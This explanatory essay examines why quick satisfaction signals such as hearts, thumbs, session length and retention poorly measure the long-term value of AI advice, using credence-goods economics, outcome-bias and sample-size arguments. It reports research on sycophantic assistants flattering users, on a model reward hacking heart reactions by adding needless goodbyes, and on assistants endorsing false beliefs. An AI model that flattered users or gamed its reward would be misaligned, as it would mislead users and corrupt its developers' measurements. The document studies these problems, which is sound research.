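# Short-term satisfaction metrics and the delayed value of good advice in AI products

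## What do AI product metrics record, and when does advice pay off?

Product metrics measure how people use a product and react to it. For an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, they include ratings of single replies, the length of conversations, return visits and paid subscriptions. Companies use these metrics to choose between versions of an assistant, and use some of them in its training. Nearly all of them are available within weeks, some within seconds. The long-term benefit of advice to a person's life or projects often comes months or years later, and in some cases nobody ever observes it.

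Much of what people want from these systems is advice. In Marketplace's *What are people using AI chatbots for* (2025), David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author of OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT, ranked "practical guidance" first among its uses, meaning personally tailored advice and instructions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, and still found them in about 6% of a sample of some 639,000. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

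### The signals and their timing

The quickest signal is the immediate rating a user gives a reply or conversation, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a heart, or a score out of five. Claude has thumb buttons under every reply, while Meta AI users press and hold a message to leave a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. The hearts clustered in companionable talk with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left one to close a conversation warmly. The rate of hearts therefore reflects only a small and unusual part of what the assistant does.

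A company can also show a user two replies to the same message side by side and ask which is better. This also takes seconds. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that ChatGPT showed users such comparisons millions of times a day.

Session length, measured in time or number of messages, is available within minutes or hours. It is hard to interpret, because a long session may come from absorbed interest or from repeated failure. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Microsoft AI handles the difficulty differently. According to Reuters' *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot*, its head, Mustafa Suleyman, has his team concentrate on the rate of successful sessions, although it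 also tracks daily and weekly active users of its Copilot assistant and how intensively they use it.

Retention, the share of users who are still active a set time after first use, takes longer to measure. Han and colleagues counted a Meta AI user as retained if that person was active between days 8 and 14 after the first active day. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A subscription can start at any time but renews monthly or yearly, so renewal is the slowest of the common signals. It is also the one that requires the user to pay. None of these metrics records what the user did with the advice.

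### From signal to launch, and to training

An A/B test randomly gives users one of two versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the versions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's routine. Once a candidate model has passed its safety checks, the company gives it to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The differences can be tiny. Han and colleagues tested two new versions of Meta's assistant against a baseline, with at least a million prompts for each. The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million replies, and the version with the smaller change received about 1,097. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 7 to 187 extra hearts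 per million, so it only just excluded zero. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the analysis treated every prompt as an independent trial even though one person sends many prompts. A candidate that wins on counts like these and fails no check has a strong case for release. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update of April 2025 on that kind of evidence, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

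Ratings also reach the assistant through a reward model, an AI model that developers train to predict human approval and then use to train the assistant. Han and colleagues built theirs from a million exchanges with Meta AI. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label *y*, which was 1 if the reply got a heart and 0 if it did not. They raised the share of replies with hearts in this set to 10%, a hundred times the natural rate. The reward model outputs a probability *p* of a heart for each example, and its training minimises −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], a penalty that grows as *p* moves away from the label. During its own training, the assistant generates four candidate replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the chosen reply more likely. This process also uses separate reward models for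 helpfulness and safety, and a penalty that limits how far the assistant can drift from its starting point.

The label 0 covers both users who disliked a reply and the far larger number who read it and moved on. Even so, the reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the assistant, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the heart rates in live tests, so developers can screen a version before any user sees it. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as retention, which they measured in a user's second week, can be much harder to model.

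### An invented example

The following case is invented. Ruth and Dana are accountants with similar salaries and about $40,000 each in savings, and both want to leave their jobs to start a business delivering home-cooked dinners. They ask the same app for advice while it is running an A/B test. Ruth's assistant encourages her, praises the idea and offers to plan the launch. Dana's advises her to keep her job and test demand first by selling dinners at weekends for two months. Each woman follows the advice.

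| When | Metrics on Ruth (encouraged) | Metrics on Dana (advised to test first) | What has happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | A heart; a 40-minute session | No rating; a 9-minute session | Ruth drafts a resignation letter. Dana, a little deflated, writes a list of families to approach. |
| Day 14 | Active most days, so retained; a new subscription | Active on day 3 and not since, so lost | Ruth has resigned and is designing a menu. Dana has sold dinners on two weekends. |
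| Month 6 | Still subscribing; heavy weekly use | Occasional use; no subscription | Ruth sells half of what she needs to break even and asks the assistant how to cut costs. Dana found few repeat customers, dropped the plan and kept her job. |
| Year 2 | Subscription cancelled, no reason given | Occasional use, as before | Ruth closed the business after 14 months, lost $35,000 and took a job at lower pay. Dana has her salary and savings and rarely thinks about the conversation. |

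If the test closes on day 14, the encouraging assistant does better on every metric. If either woman had seen both replies side by side on day 0, she would probably have picked the encouraging one too. By month 6 the gap in the metrics is wider, partly because Ruth has more to ask about as her business struggles. Her cancellation is the first entry related to the failure, and it is recorded in the same way as any other cancellation.

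Suppose instead that demand for dinners had been strong. Ruth's business thrives, and Dana misses a good year because of caution. Both women's rows of the record could remain unchanged up to day 14, so the early figures would support the same launch decision regardless of which reply was better advice. The example is biased in one respect, since some users reward a frank answer and a cautious assistant would not necessarily lose every test.

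Anthropic's researchers give a blunter version of Ruth's conversation as an example of sycophancy, which is telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In their version, the assistant agrees that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". *Are you the customer, or the product?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, describes a user who wants to quit their job and day-trade full time after three profitable months. The essay attributes the reliance on users' reactions to cost, because reactions are cheap to gather, while finding out whether an answer benefited someone is slow and expensive. It recommends judging an assistant by whether the decision turned out well a month later. That is a better test than enjoyment, but a month would be too early for Ruth, who at that point is busy and hopeful and still has most of her savings.

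### When the value of advice shows

Early signals measure the value of some kinds of advice better than others. A programmer who pastes in an error message and applies the suggested change can run the program again and see within minutes whether the error is gone. A thumbs-up at that point reflects the result as well as the style of the reply. A fix that works today may contain a security hole that surfaces next year, but for most small technical questions, users see the benefit at about the time they give the rating.

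It takes a long time to find out whether a career choice was good, and the same is true of many decisions about savings, medical treatment or marriage. By then, a recession or a new manager may have affected the outcome as much as the advice did, and the user may no longer connect the outcome with the advice.

People sometimes never see the value of advice they took, because it worked by preventing a loss. If a traveller takes an assistant's advice to swap a tight flight connection for a later one, and never learns whether the first flight ran late, she observes only a longer wait at the airport. Dana's case, included among the career choices, is also an example, because she never experienced the business failure she avoided. A prevented loss can still appear in a comparison of groups. If ten thousand travellers received that advice and ten thousand similar ones did not, the second group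 would miss more flights, although no single traveller could tell whether the advice had made or would have made a difference for her.

### Credence goods

Economists call a purchase a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the term to an earlier classification by Phillip Nelson. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, set out the full scheme. Buyers already know the characteristics of ordinary goods such as petrol, inspect search goods such as clothes before buying, and discover the quality of experience goods such as wine by consuming them. With credence goods, such as car repairs and medical treatments, buyers remain unsure of the quality afterwards.

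Economists define credence goods in two ways. Dulleck and colleagues use the term for goods whose buyers can observe how much good the purchase did but cannot judge whether its type or quality was the one they needed. Other economists apply it to any good whose qualities are expensive to check after purchase, such as organic food, where buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it. Advice fits the narrower definition from Dulleck and colleagues better, because Ruth and Dana can each see how her own life is going but not how the other reply would have served her.

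Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, illustrate the point with a car that needs only a motor adjustment. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the car runs and the owner notices no difference, because she can observe only whether the problem still exists. They call this overtreatment, and they call a repair that falls short of the need undertreatment. An assistant that urged every would-be founder to spend two months testing demand would likewise overtreat some of them, who would go on to succeed and might well credit the test. Bad outcomes are also inconclusive. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, remarks that a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. Similarly, Ruth's failure does not prove that she got bad advice.

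*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) applies the framework to markets where AI models supply medical, financial and legal advice, but the fit is imperfect. In the standard model, the expert learns what the customer needs through diagnosis, and the problem is that the expert is tempted to cheat. The company behind an AI assistant generally does not know whether Ruth should leave her job, and it does not learn how her decision turned out. The quality of the advice can therefore stay hidden from both buyer and seller even when neither is dishonest.

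Repeat business does not reliably solve the problem. In a laboratory market with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues let some buyers recognise the sellers who had served them before, so that good sellers could earn a reputation. This had little effect on the market's efficiency, whereas requiring sellers to provide sufficient quality had a large effect. Comparing groups of customers can reveal what individual customers cannot learn from their own experience. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than physicians and their families were.

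Chat transcripts don't contain this kind of comparison. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind and give only a limited view of how people acted afterwards. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. What could a company measure, early or late, to find out whether its assistant's advice helped people, and how much of that benefit would the measurement capture?

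## Why is the value of good advice so hard to observe?

The value of a piece of advice is the outcome a person can expect with it, minus the outcome the same person could expect under a stated alternative. In symbols,

V = E[Y(advice)] − E[Y(alternative)].

Y is how well the person's life or project has gone by a chosen date, measured in money, health or something else. E is the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. "With the advice" means the person received it, whether or not they acted on it.

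The second term is a counterfactual, so nobody observes it. We cannot use Dana's two years to tell how Ruth's would have gone after the cautious reply, because Dana is a different person who met different customers.

### Compared with what?

The definition has to include the alternative because the value of the advice depends on it. Suppose a man with credit-card debt asks an assistant for a repayment plan, and with its advice he can expect to pay $2,600 in interest over three years. He would have paid $4,000 on his own, $3,200 with a friend's help, $2,900 after a web search and $2,500 with a rival model's plan. The assistant's advice is then worth $1,400 compared with no advice, $600 compared with the friend's help, $300 compared with the search and minus $100 compared with the rival model's plan. A company choosing between the two models needs the last figure, but finding out whether assistants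 do people any good requires knowing what this man would otherwise have done.

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin argues that much of the public debate skips this step. One of his examples is a study in *Science*, which reported that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and that people were less willing to repair a quarrel after talking to a sycophantic AI than after talking to a non-sycophantic one. The humans in the comparison were mostly anonymous strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. In one experiment, the researchers told the non-sycophantic AI to treat the user's conduct as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Tappin accepts that the study measured the effect of more sycophancy compared with less. But most people who have quarreled with someone would otherwise talk to a spouse or a friend, who might flatter them just as much.

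He finds in other experiments too that a chatbot's measured benefit depends on what it is compared with. In an experiment on loneliness, 15 minutes of talking with GPT-3 helped about as much as talking with a stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not help. In experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, people who consulted ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but no more accurate than people who searched the web. Chatbots had mixed results when compared with texts written by experts. Many of these experiments used older models, so their results may not hold for current ones, but the choice of comparison matters just as much as the model's age.

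Tappin thinks the correct comparison for measuring the effect on society is with what people would have been doing otherwise. Researchers know little about what that is, because digital records miss conversations with friends and people's accounts of their own habits are unreliable. Adoption also changes the alternatives, since a friend who would once have answered a call may now be busy using a chatbot too.

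One experiment shows how much an AI's measured effect can depend on what it is compared with. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a pool of 30, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary AI, chatted with one prompted to be more sycophantic, or went straight to their decision. The ordinary AI mostly raised points in favour of the user's leaning. Even so, compared with no chat, it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together and raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely results vary from person to person.) The more sycophantic AI had no detectable effect on the gap between those choices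 compared with no chat, so a researcher who made only that comparison might call it harmless. But it was clearly worse than the ordinary AI at narrowing the gap, and a researcher who compared only the two AIs might call it harmful.

Users' ratings of advice also do not establish its value, because people can rate one adviser much higher than another without a detectable difference in what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after a chat with ChatGPT, a chat with another participant, or no advice. People rated the AI's advice 0.89 standard deviations higher in quality than the human's. Average donations were £25.8 with AI advice, £28.3 with human advice and £30.4 with none, and the differences were not statistically significant.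 When AI and human advisers suggested an amount, they suggested nearly the same one, about £36. The experiment cannot show who was better off, because a donation has no right answer.

### A check-up that usually finds nothing

Even when it is clear what would have happened without the advice, one person's experience can be a poor guide to its value because of chance. Suppose an assistant advises homeowners to pay an electrician $100 to check their wiring, and each check has a 1% chance of averting a fire that would cost $50,000. Compared with doing nothing, the advice is worth an average of 0.01 × $50,000 − $100 = $400 per home. Yet about 99 of every 100 owners who follow it pay $100 and get nothing back. The other owner is $49,900 better off, but she sees only a repaired connection and a bill, because the fire never happened.

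Suppose each owner could see both of her possible futures and vote for the advice that served her better. "Don't bother" would win by 99 votes to 1. Votes and thumbs-up ratings count how many people prefer the advice, but its value depends on how much each person gains or loses. Asking other owners would not help much, because among a hundred who skip the check, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none has a fire. In that case, they would all seem to have made a sensible choice.

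The check is worth its price if the chance that it averts a fire is above 0.2% ($100 divided by $50,000). Whether the advice is good therefore depends on a small probability, which can't be estimated from a single home. An owner who pays for the check and finds nothing wrong has made a good decision, given what she could know, but ends up slightly worse off than her neighbour who skipped it.

### Outcome bias

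People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed this in five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In the first, 20 students judged 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated that decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions. Near the end, the experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

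Twenty students are a small sample, but a larger study found the same effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Most of these participants, unlike the students, thought that outcomes should count. The 44 who thought outcomes should not count still gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death.

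Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments suggests that users would not judge advice fairly even if someone could tell them how the other option would have turned out. Students read about a man who chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice at 15.1 if they read that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 if they read that it would have won. The result of the forgone gamble was also a matter of luck, and it distorted their judgement in the same direction.

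In the last experiment, 111 students said how willing they were to let a classmate choose between decks of cards on their behalf, with a prize for drawing red. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. But the classmate who lost had made the better decisions, because switching makes sense after drawing a black card from the unknown deck, not after drawing a red one. If users of an AI assistant behave the same way, some will stop using a good assistant after bad luck.

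Outcomes are still useful evidence in some circumstances. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew, if the person judging the decision doesn't already know that. The outcomes of a series of similar decisions also help people estimate the probabilities. Someone could learn a good deal about how common dangerous faults are from the records of ten thousand wiring checks, but almost nothing from one uneventful check.

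### Ignored advice, other causes and delay

Some owners will ignore the advice, and only follow-up can show how many. If one in four books the check, the average gain from giving the advice falls from $400 to $100.

Comparing owners who followed the advice with those who did not would probably overstate its value, because careful people are more likely to book a check and probably have fewer fires anyway. Online advertising has the same problem. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) gives the example of an advert that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra buyer, so it pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the people who see it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who do not, that difference would be about 600 times as large as the advert's effect. Randomly assigning the advice,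 or an encouragement to take it, removes this bias.

Randomisation doesn't remove the noise, however. A household's finances in a given year depend on wages, illness, a broken car and much else. If the standard deviation of those finances is $20,000, the $400 gain is 0.02 standard deviations.

Waiting for the outcome adds noise. If new shocks of the same size arrive independently each year, their variances add up, so after four years the standard deviation has doubled to $40,000 and the same $400 is only 0.01 standard deviations. The product also changes during the wait. Conlon and Schwardmann used the model Claude Sonnet 4 to rate other models' replies, but its developer withdrew it, so they had to use a successor for the newest ones. Ruth's business took 14 months to fail, and by the time a company learned of it, the assistant that had encouraged her might no longer be available.

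### How many users would it take?

With randomisation, the remaining question is how many users a company needs to tell a small effect from noise. Statisticians write the effect as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. They usually accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none (the significance level), and ask for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists (the power). With two groups of equal size, the general formula in J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that runs randomised trials of social programmes, then gives the number of users per arm, meaning in each group:

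n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

An estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. For 80% of estimates to pass that threshold, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Each group therefore needs about 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*s*²/*d*² people, or 15.7*s*²/*d*², where *s* is the standard deviation of the outcome and *d* is the size of the effect. The formula includes the factor of 2 because the averages of both groups are uncertain. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, rounds 15.7 up to 16 and recommends memorising the formula. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

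Two versions of an assistant will often give the same advice. Suppose they differ for one user in ten, and the better advice improves that user's outcome by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect by a common rule of thumb. The average effect over all users, *d*, is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the test needs 15.7 / 0.02², or about 39,000 users per arm. If the company measures the outcome with a follow-up survey that 40% of users answer, it must start with about 98,000 per arm.

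| Users whose advice differs | *d* over all users | Outcomes needed per arm | Users per arm if 40% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2 | about 390 | about 980 |
| One in two | 0.1 | about 1,600 | about 3,900 |
| One in ten | 0.02 | about 39,000 | about 98,000 |
| One in a hundred | 0.002 | about 3.9 million | about 9.8 million |

These figures treat the 0.2 as an average over everyone whose advice differs. If only half of those people act on the advice, and the 0.2 applies only to them, every number of users in the table must be multiplied by four. If a quarter do, the multiplier is sixteen. Doyle's *Quick guide to power calculations* warns researchers against being too optimistic about participation for this reason. The last column also assumes that people who answer the survey resemble those who do not. If disappointed users of one version are less likely to reply, the bias could easily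 exceed 0.02, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

The company could reduce the number of outcomes it needs by running both versions on every question, then randomising and following up only the users for whom the advice differs. Among these users the effect is 0.2, so about 390 outcomes per arm are enough. If the advice differs for one user in ten, the company would find them among about 3,900 users per arm. For programmes that few people join, Doyle similarly suggests randomising people only after they have agreed to take part. The company would also need a reliable way to tell a real difference in advice from a difference in wording.

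Small experiments are easy to misread. The donation study by Maier and colleagues had about 140 decision-makers in each condition. By the same formula, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly £8. It would almost certainly have missed an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, so its null result is no evidence against effects of that size. When a small experiment finds a significant effect, it tends to overestimate the effect's size, because only an unusually large estimate could have reached significance.

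Advertisers have worked with effects this small for years. In the typical retail campaign that Lewis and Rao describe, a healthy profit required an extra 35 cents in sales per person, while the standard deviation of sales was $75. That makes *d* about 0.0047, so an experiment would need roughly 700,000 people per arm. With 200,000 people in total, it would miss the effect 74% of the time. The published version of the paper, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports on 25 large field experiments. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical experiment could not distinguish a large profit from a large loss, even though the advertisers had detailed sales records and needed to wait only a few weeks. Advice has one advantage over adverts, because a single reply about a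 career or an operation can affect someone's life far more than an advert can affect their spending.

No sample, however large, can show whether the advice in one particular conversation helped, because we can't observe what would have happened without it. Others can still assess whether the advice made sense given what the user had told the assistant and what anyone could have known that day. Baron and Hershey similarly suggest reviewing a bad outcome from the decision-maker's position at the time.

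The largest companies can average results over very many users. Conlon and Schwardmann put ChatGPT's audience at a billion people a week, and two arms of 98,000 would be about 0.02% of them. But an average for all users may hide that advice helps people with debts but harms them with careers, so each topic needs its own sample. Anthropic's counts imply that only about 1.6% of conversations sought personal guidance on careers. Collecting 39,000 career conversations for one arm would therefore take about 2.5 million conversations, or more than 6 million if 40% of people answered the follow-up.

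## What happens when AI advice is judged by immediate reactions?

Measuring outcomes is slow and takes tens of thousands of users, so companies mostly judge advice by how people immediately react to it. This would do little harm if people reliably rated better advice more highly. Teaching offers a good test of whether they do, because universities collect students' ratings of each professor and can look up how the same students did in later courses.

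### Popular professors and later grades

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy randomly assigns students to sections of its required courses, so the strongest students cannot pick the most popular professors. Everyone taking introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exams. One professor marks question 1 for all students, another marks question 2, and so on, so none can mark their own class more generously. All students must later take courses that build on calculus, such as aeronautical engineering, even if they plan to major in the humanities.

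For each calculus professor, Carrell and West estimated how much better or worse than expected the professor's students did in calculus and in the later courses. They then compared both estimates with the professor's average scores on student evaluation forms. On all six questions they examined, professors with higher scores had students who did better in calculus but worse in the later courses, although three of the six relationships with later performance were significant only at the looser 10% level.

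Students rated how effective the instructor had been in "facilitating my learning". Professors' ranks on this rating correlated at 0.36 with their ranks for students' calculus results, but at −0.31 with their ranks for students' results in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best evaluations.

Students of associate and full professors did worse in calculus than students of lecturers, but better afterwards. Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. All the professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught more closely to it while senior professors covered more material.

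These differences between professors were small. Replacing an average professor with one who was a standard deviation better raised students' results by about 5% of a standard deviation, whether in calculus or in the later courses. The reversal may also be specific to calculus. Carrell and West's 2008 working paper of the same title covered other subjects as well, and across all of them evaluations were only "poor predictors" of later achievement. The safest reading is that students' ratings reflected how well a professor had prepared them for the coming exam, which they could judge, and did not predict how well they would do in engineering a year later.

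### Advice about quarrels

People also give high ratings to AI advice that takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* study that Ben Tappin criticised for its choice of comparison, also includes data on what people thought of the replies. The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels, taken from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with an AI that had been set up to be sycophantic or not.

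In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic AI rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on beliefs and intentions were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

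The Decoder, a technology news site, reproduces a typical case from the study. Someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair", so at least some of them mistook flattery for an impartial opinion. In one experiment, the researchers also varied whether replies sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. This made no significant difference to the replies' rated quality or to people's intentions, so making a sycophantic assistant sound more neutral would probably not fix the problem.

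It is less clear that the sycophantic replies were worse advice. In the imagined quarrels, the replies could at least be compared with a crowd's verdict. In the live chats, nobody established who had been in the right, and the non-sycophantic AI disapproved anyway. Cheng and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint of the study that they steered people towards ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Someone who had behaved well but then apologised may have been worse off. The researchers tried neutral replies, but participants tended to read them as agreement, so the study had no neutral condition. It also recorded people's intentions straight after the chat, but not whether they later made up with their friend or relative.

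The preference is easy to detect. In the live chats, the gap in rated quality was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the width of its confidence interval. By the earlier sample-size formula, a company would need about 150 ratings per arm to detect a gap of that size, compared with 39,000 outcomes per arm to detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in how people's lives went. A company that measured both would learn which version users liked long before it learned which one had helped them.

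### Ratings of real conversations with Claude

Users of a product choose when to give a thumbs up or thumbs down, unlike participants in experiments, who rate what researchers ask them to rate. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied such ratings for Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They first used an AI classifier to check 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks: Claude distorting the user's beliefs about reality, the user handing moral judgements over to Claude, and the user handing over personal decisions or actions. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them, and the users appeared to send them unchanged.

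Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true of all three kinds of risk and consistent across topics.

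The researchers then looked for signs that the risk had become real. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their own values or made judgements that did not reflect those values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". But approval was still above average where users had adopted false beliefs. Some had ended relationships or lost money because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, and most of them still believed it. A bad outcome lowers a rating only if the user recognises it as bad and connects it with the advice.

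The low ratings for regretted actions are weaker evidence than they seem. The classifier identified these cases partly by the users' regret, so low ratings were to be expected. It also processed each conversation separately, so it could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. Ruth, whose business failed after 14 months, would probably never have gone back to tell the assistant.

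There are other reasons to be cautious about the high ratings. The users who rate conversations are self-selected. They rated whole conversations without rating alternative replies, so they may have liked these conversations for some other reason, such as emotional support at a difficult time. Risk also doesn't always lead to harm, since someone who wants help wording a hard message, and gets it, may be well served. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, and not only a short-term preference.

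They also tested whether a reward model would pass the preference on to an assistant. They wrote 3,600 conversations intended to tempt an AI into taking over the user's judgement, kept the 360 that worked best, and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model labelled whether each reply was disempowering. If a user asked for a moral verdict, for example, a reply that simply gave one counted as disempowering, while a reply that referred the user back to their own values did not. The researchers then used a reward model to choose the best reply from a growing number of candidates, which imitates increasingly strong training.

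Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. As the number of candidate replies grew, the share of disempowering replies among the model's choices barely changed. The model therefore showed neither the strong preference for such replies that the thumbs-up data might have suggested nor a tendency to avoid them. The labels were noisy, sometimes differing between replies with no apparent difference, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

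### Training an assistant to earn hearts

Ratings change the advice people get only when a company acts on them. Han and colleagues at Meta showed the effects in unusual detail by training otherwise identical assistants to seek heart reactions to different degrees.

Han and colleagues first looked for a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and connected with long-term satisfaction, which they measured by retention. They compared users who had reacted differently on their first day, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts each had sent. Users who had given hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of replies had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Hearts had the strongest link to retention, so they built their reward model on hearts.

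Next, they trained the baseline and two new versions of the assistant, varying only the weight on the reward model for hearts. The helpfulness scores in the table come from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices between replies.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
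| Hearts in the live test, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that after the training, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the moderate version and 28% more to the aggressive one, which put more weight on hearts. The statistical evidence is much stronger for the larger gain. But helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one.

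The most visible change in the replies was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat or companionship. The reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so it did little to reward accuracy. It also sometimes marked down justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal.

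The goodbyes come from users' habit of leaving a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have a heart. The assistant learned to say goodbye before conversations ended. In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version wished them well and said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose.

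Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because of their link with retention, but that link doesn't justify the training. People who enjoy the product may both leave hearts and come back, in which case extra hearts would not make anyone stay. Even if hearts did cause retention, the effect would be tiny. The aggressive version raised the share of replies with a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%. If a rise of ten percentage points in that share increases the odds of retention by 8%, a rise of 0.028 points increases them by about 0.02%. The live test counted hearts, so it does not show whether retention rose, and an assistant that keeps saying goodbye could well have lowered it.

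Han and colleagues preferred the moderate version because they did not see repeated goodbyes in it, although its rate of "bye" was still nearly three times the baseline. They suggest rewarding a reply for hearts only if it already scores highly on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores together. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the user might reasonably expect a goodbye, but not in reply to gibberish.

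### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

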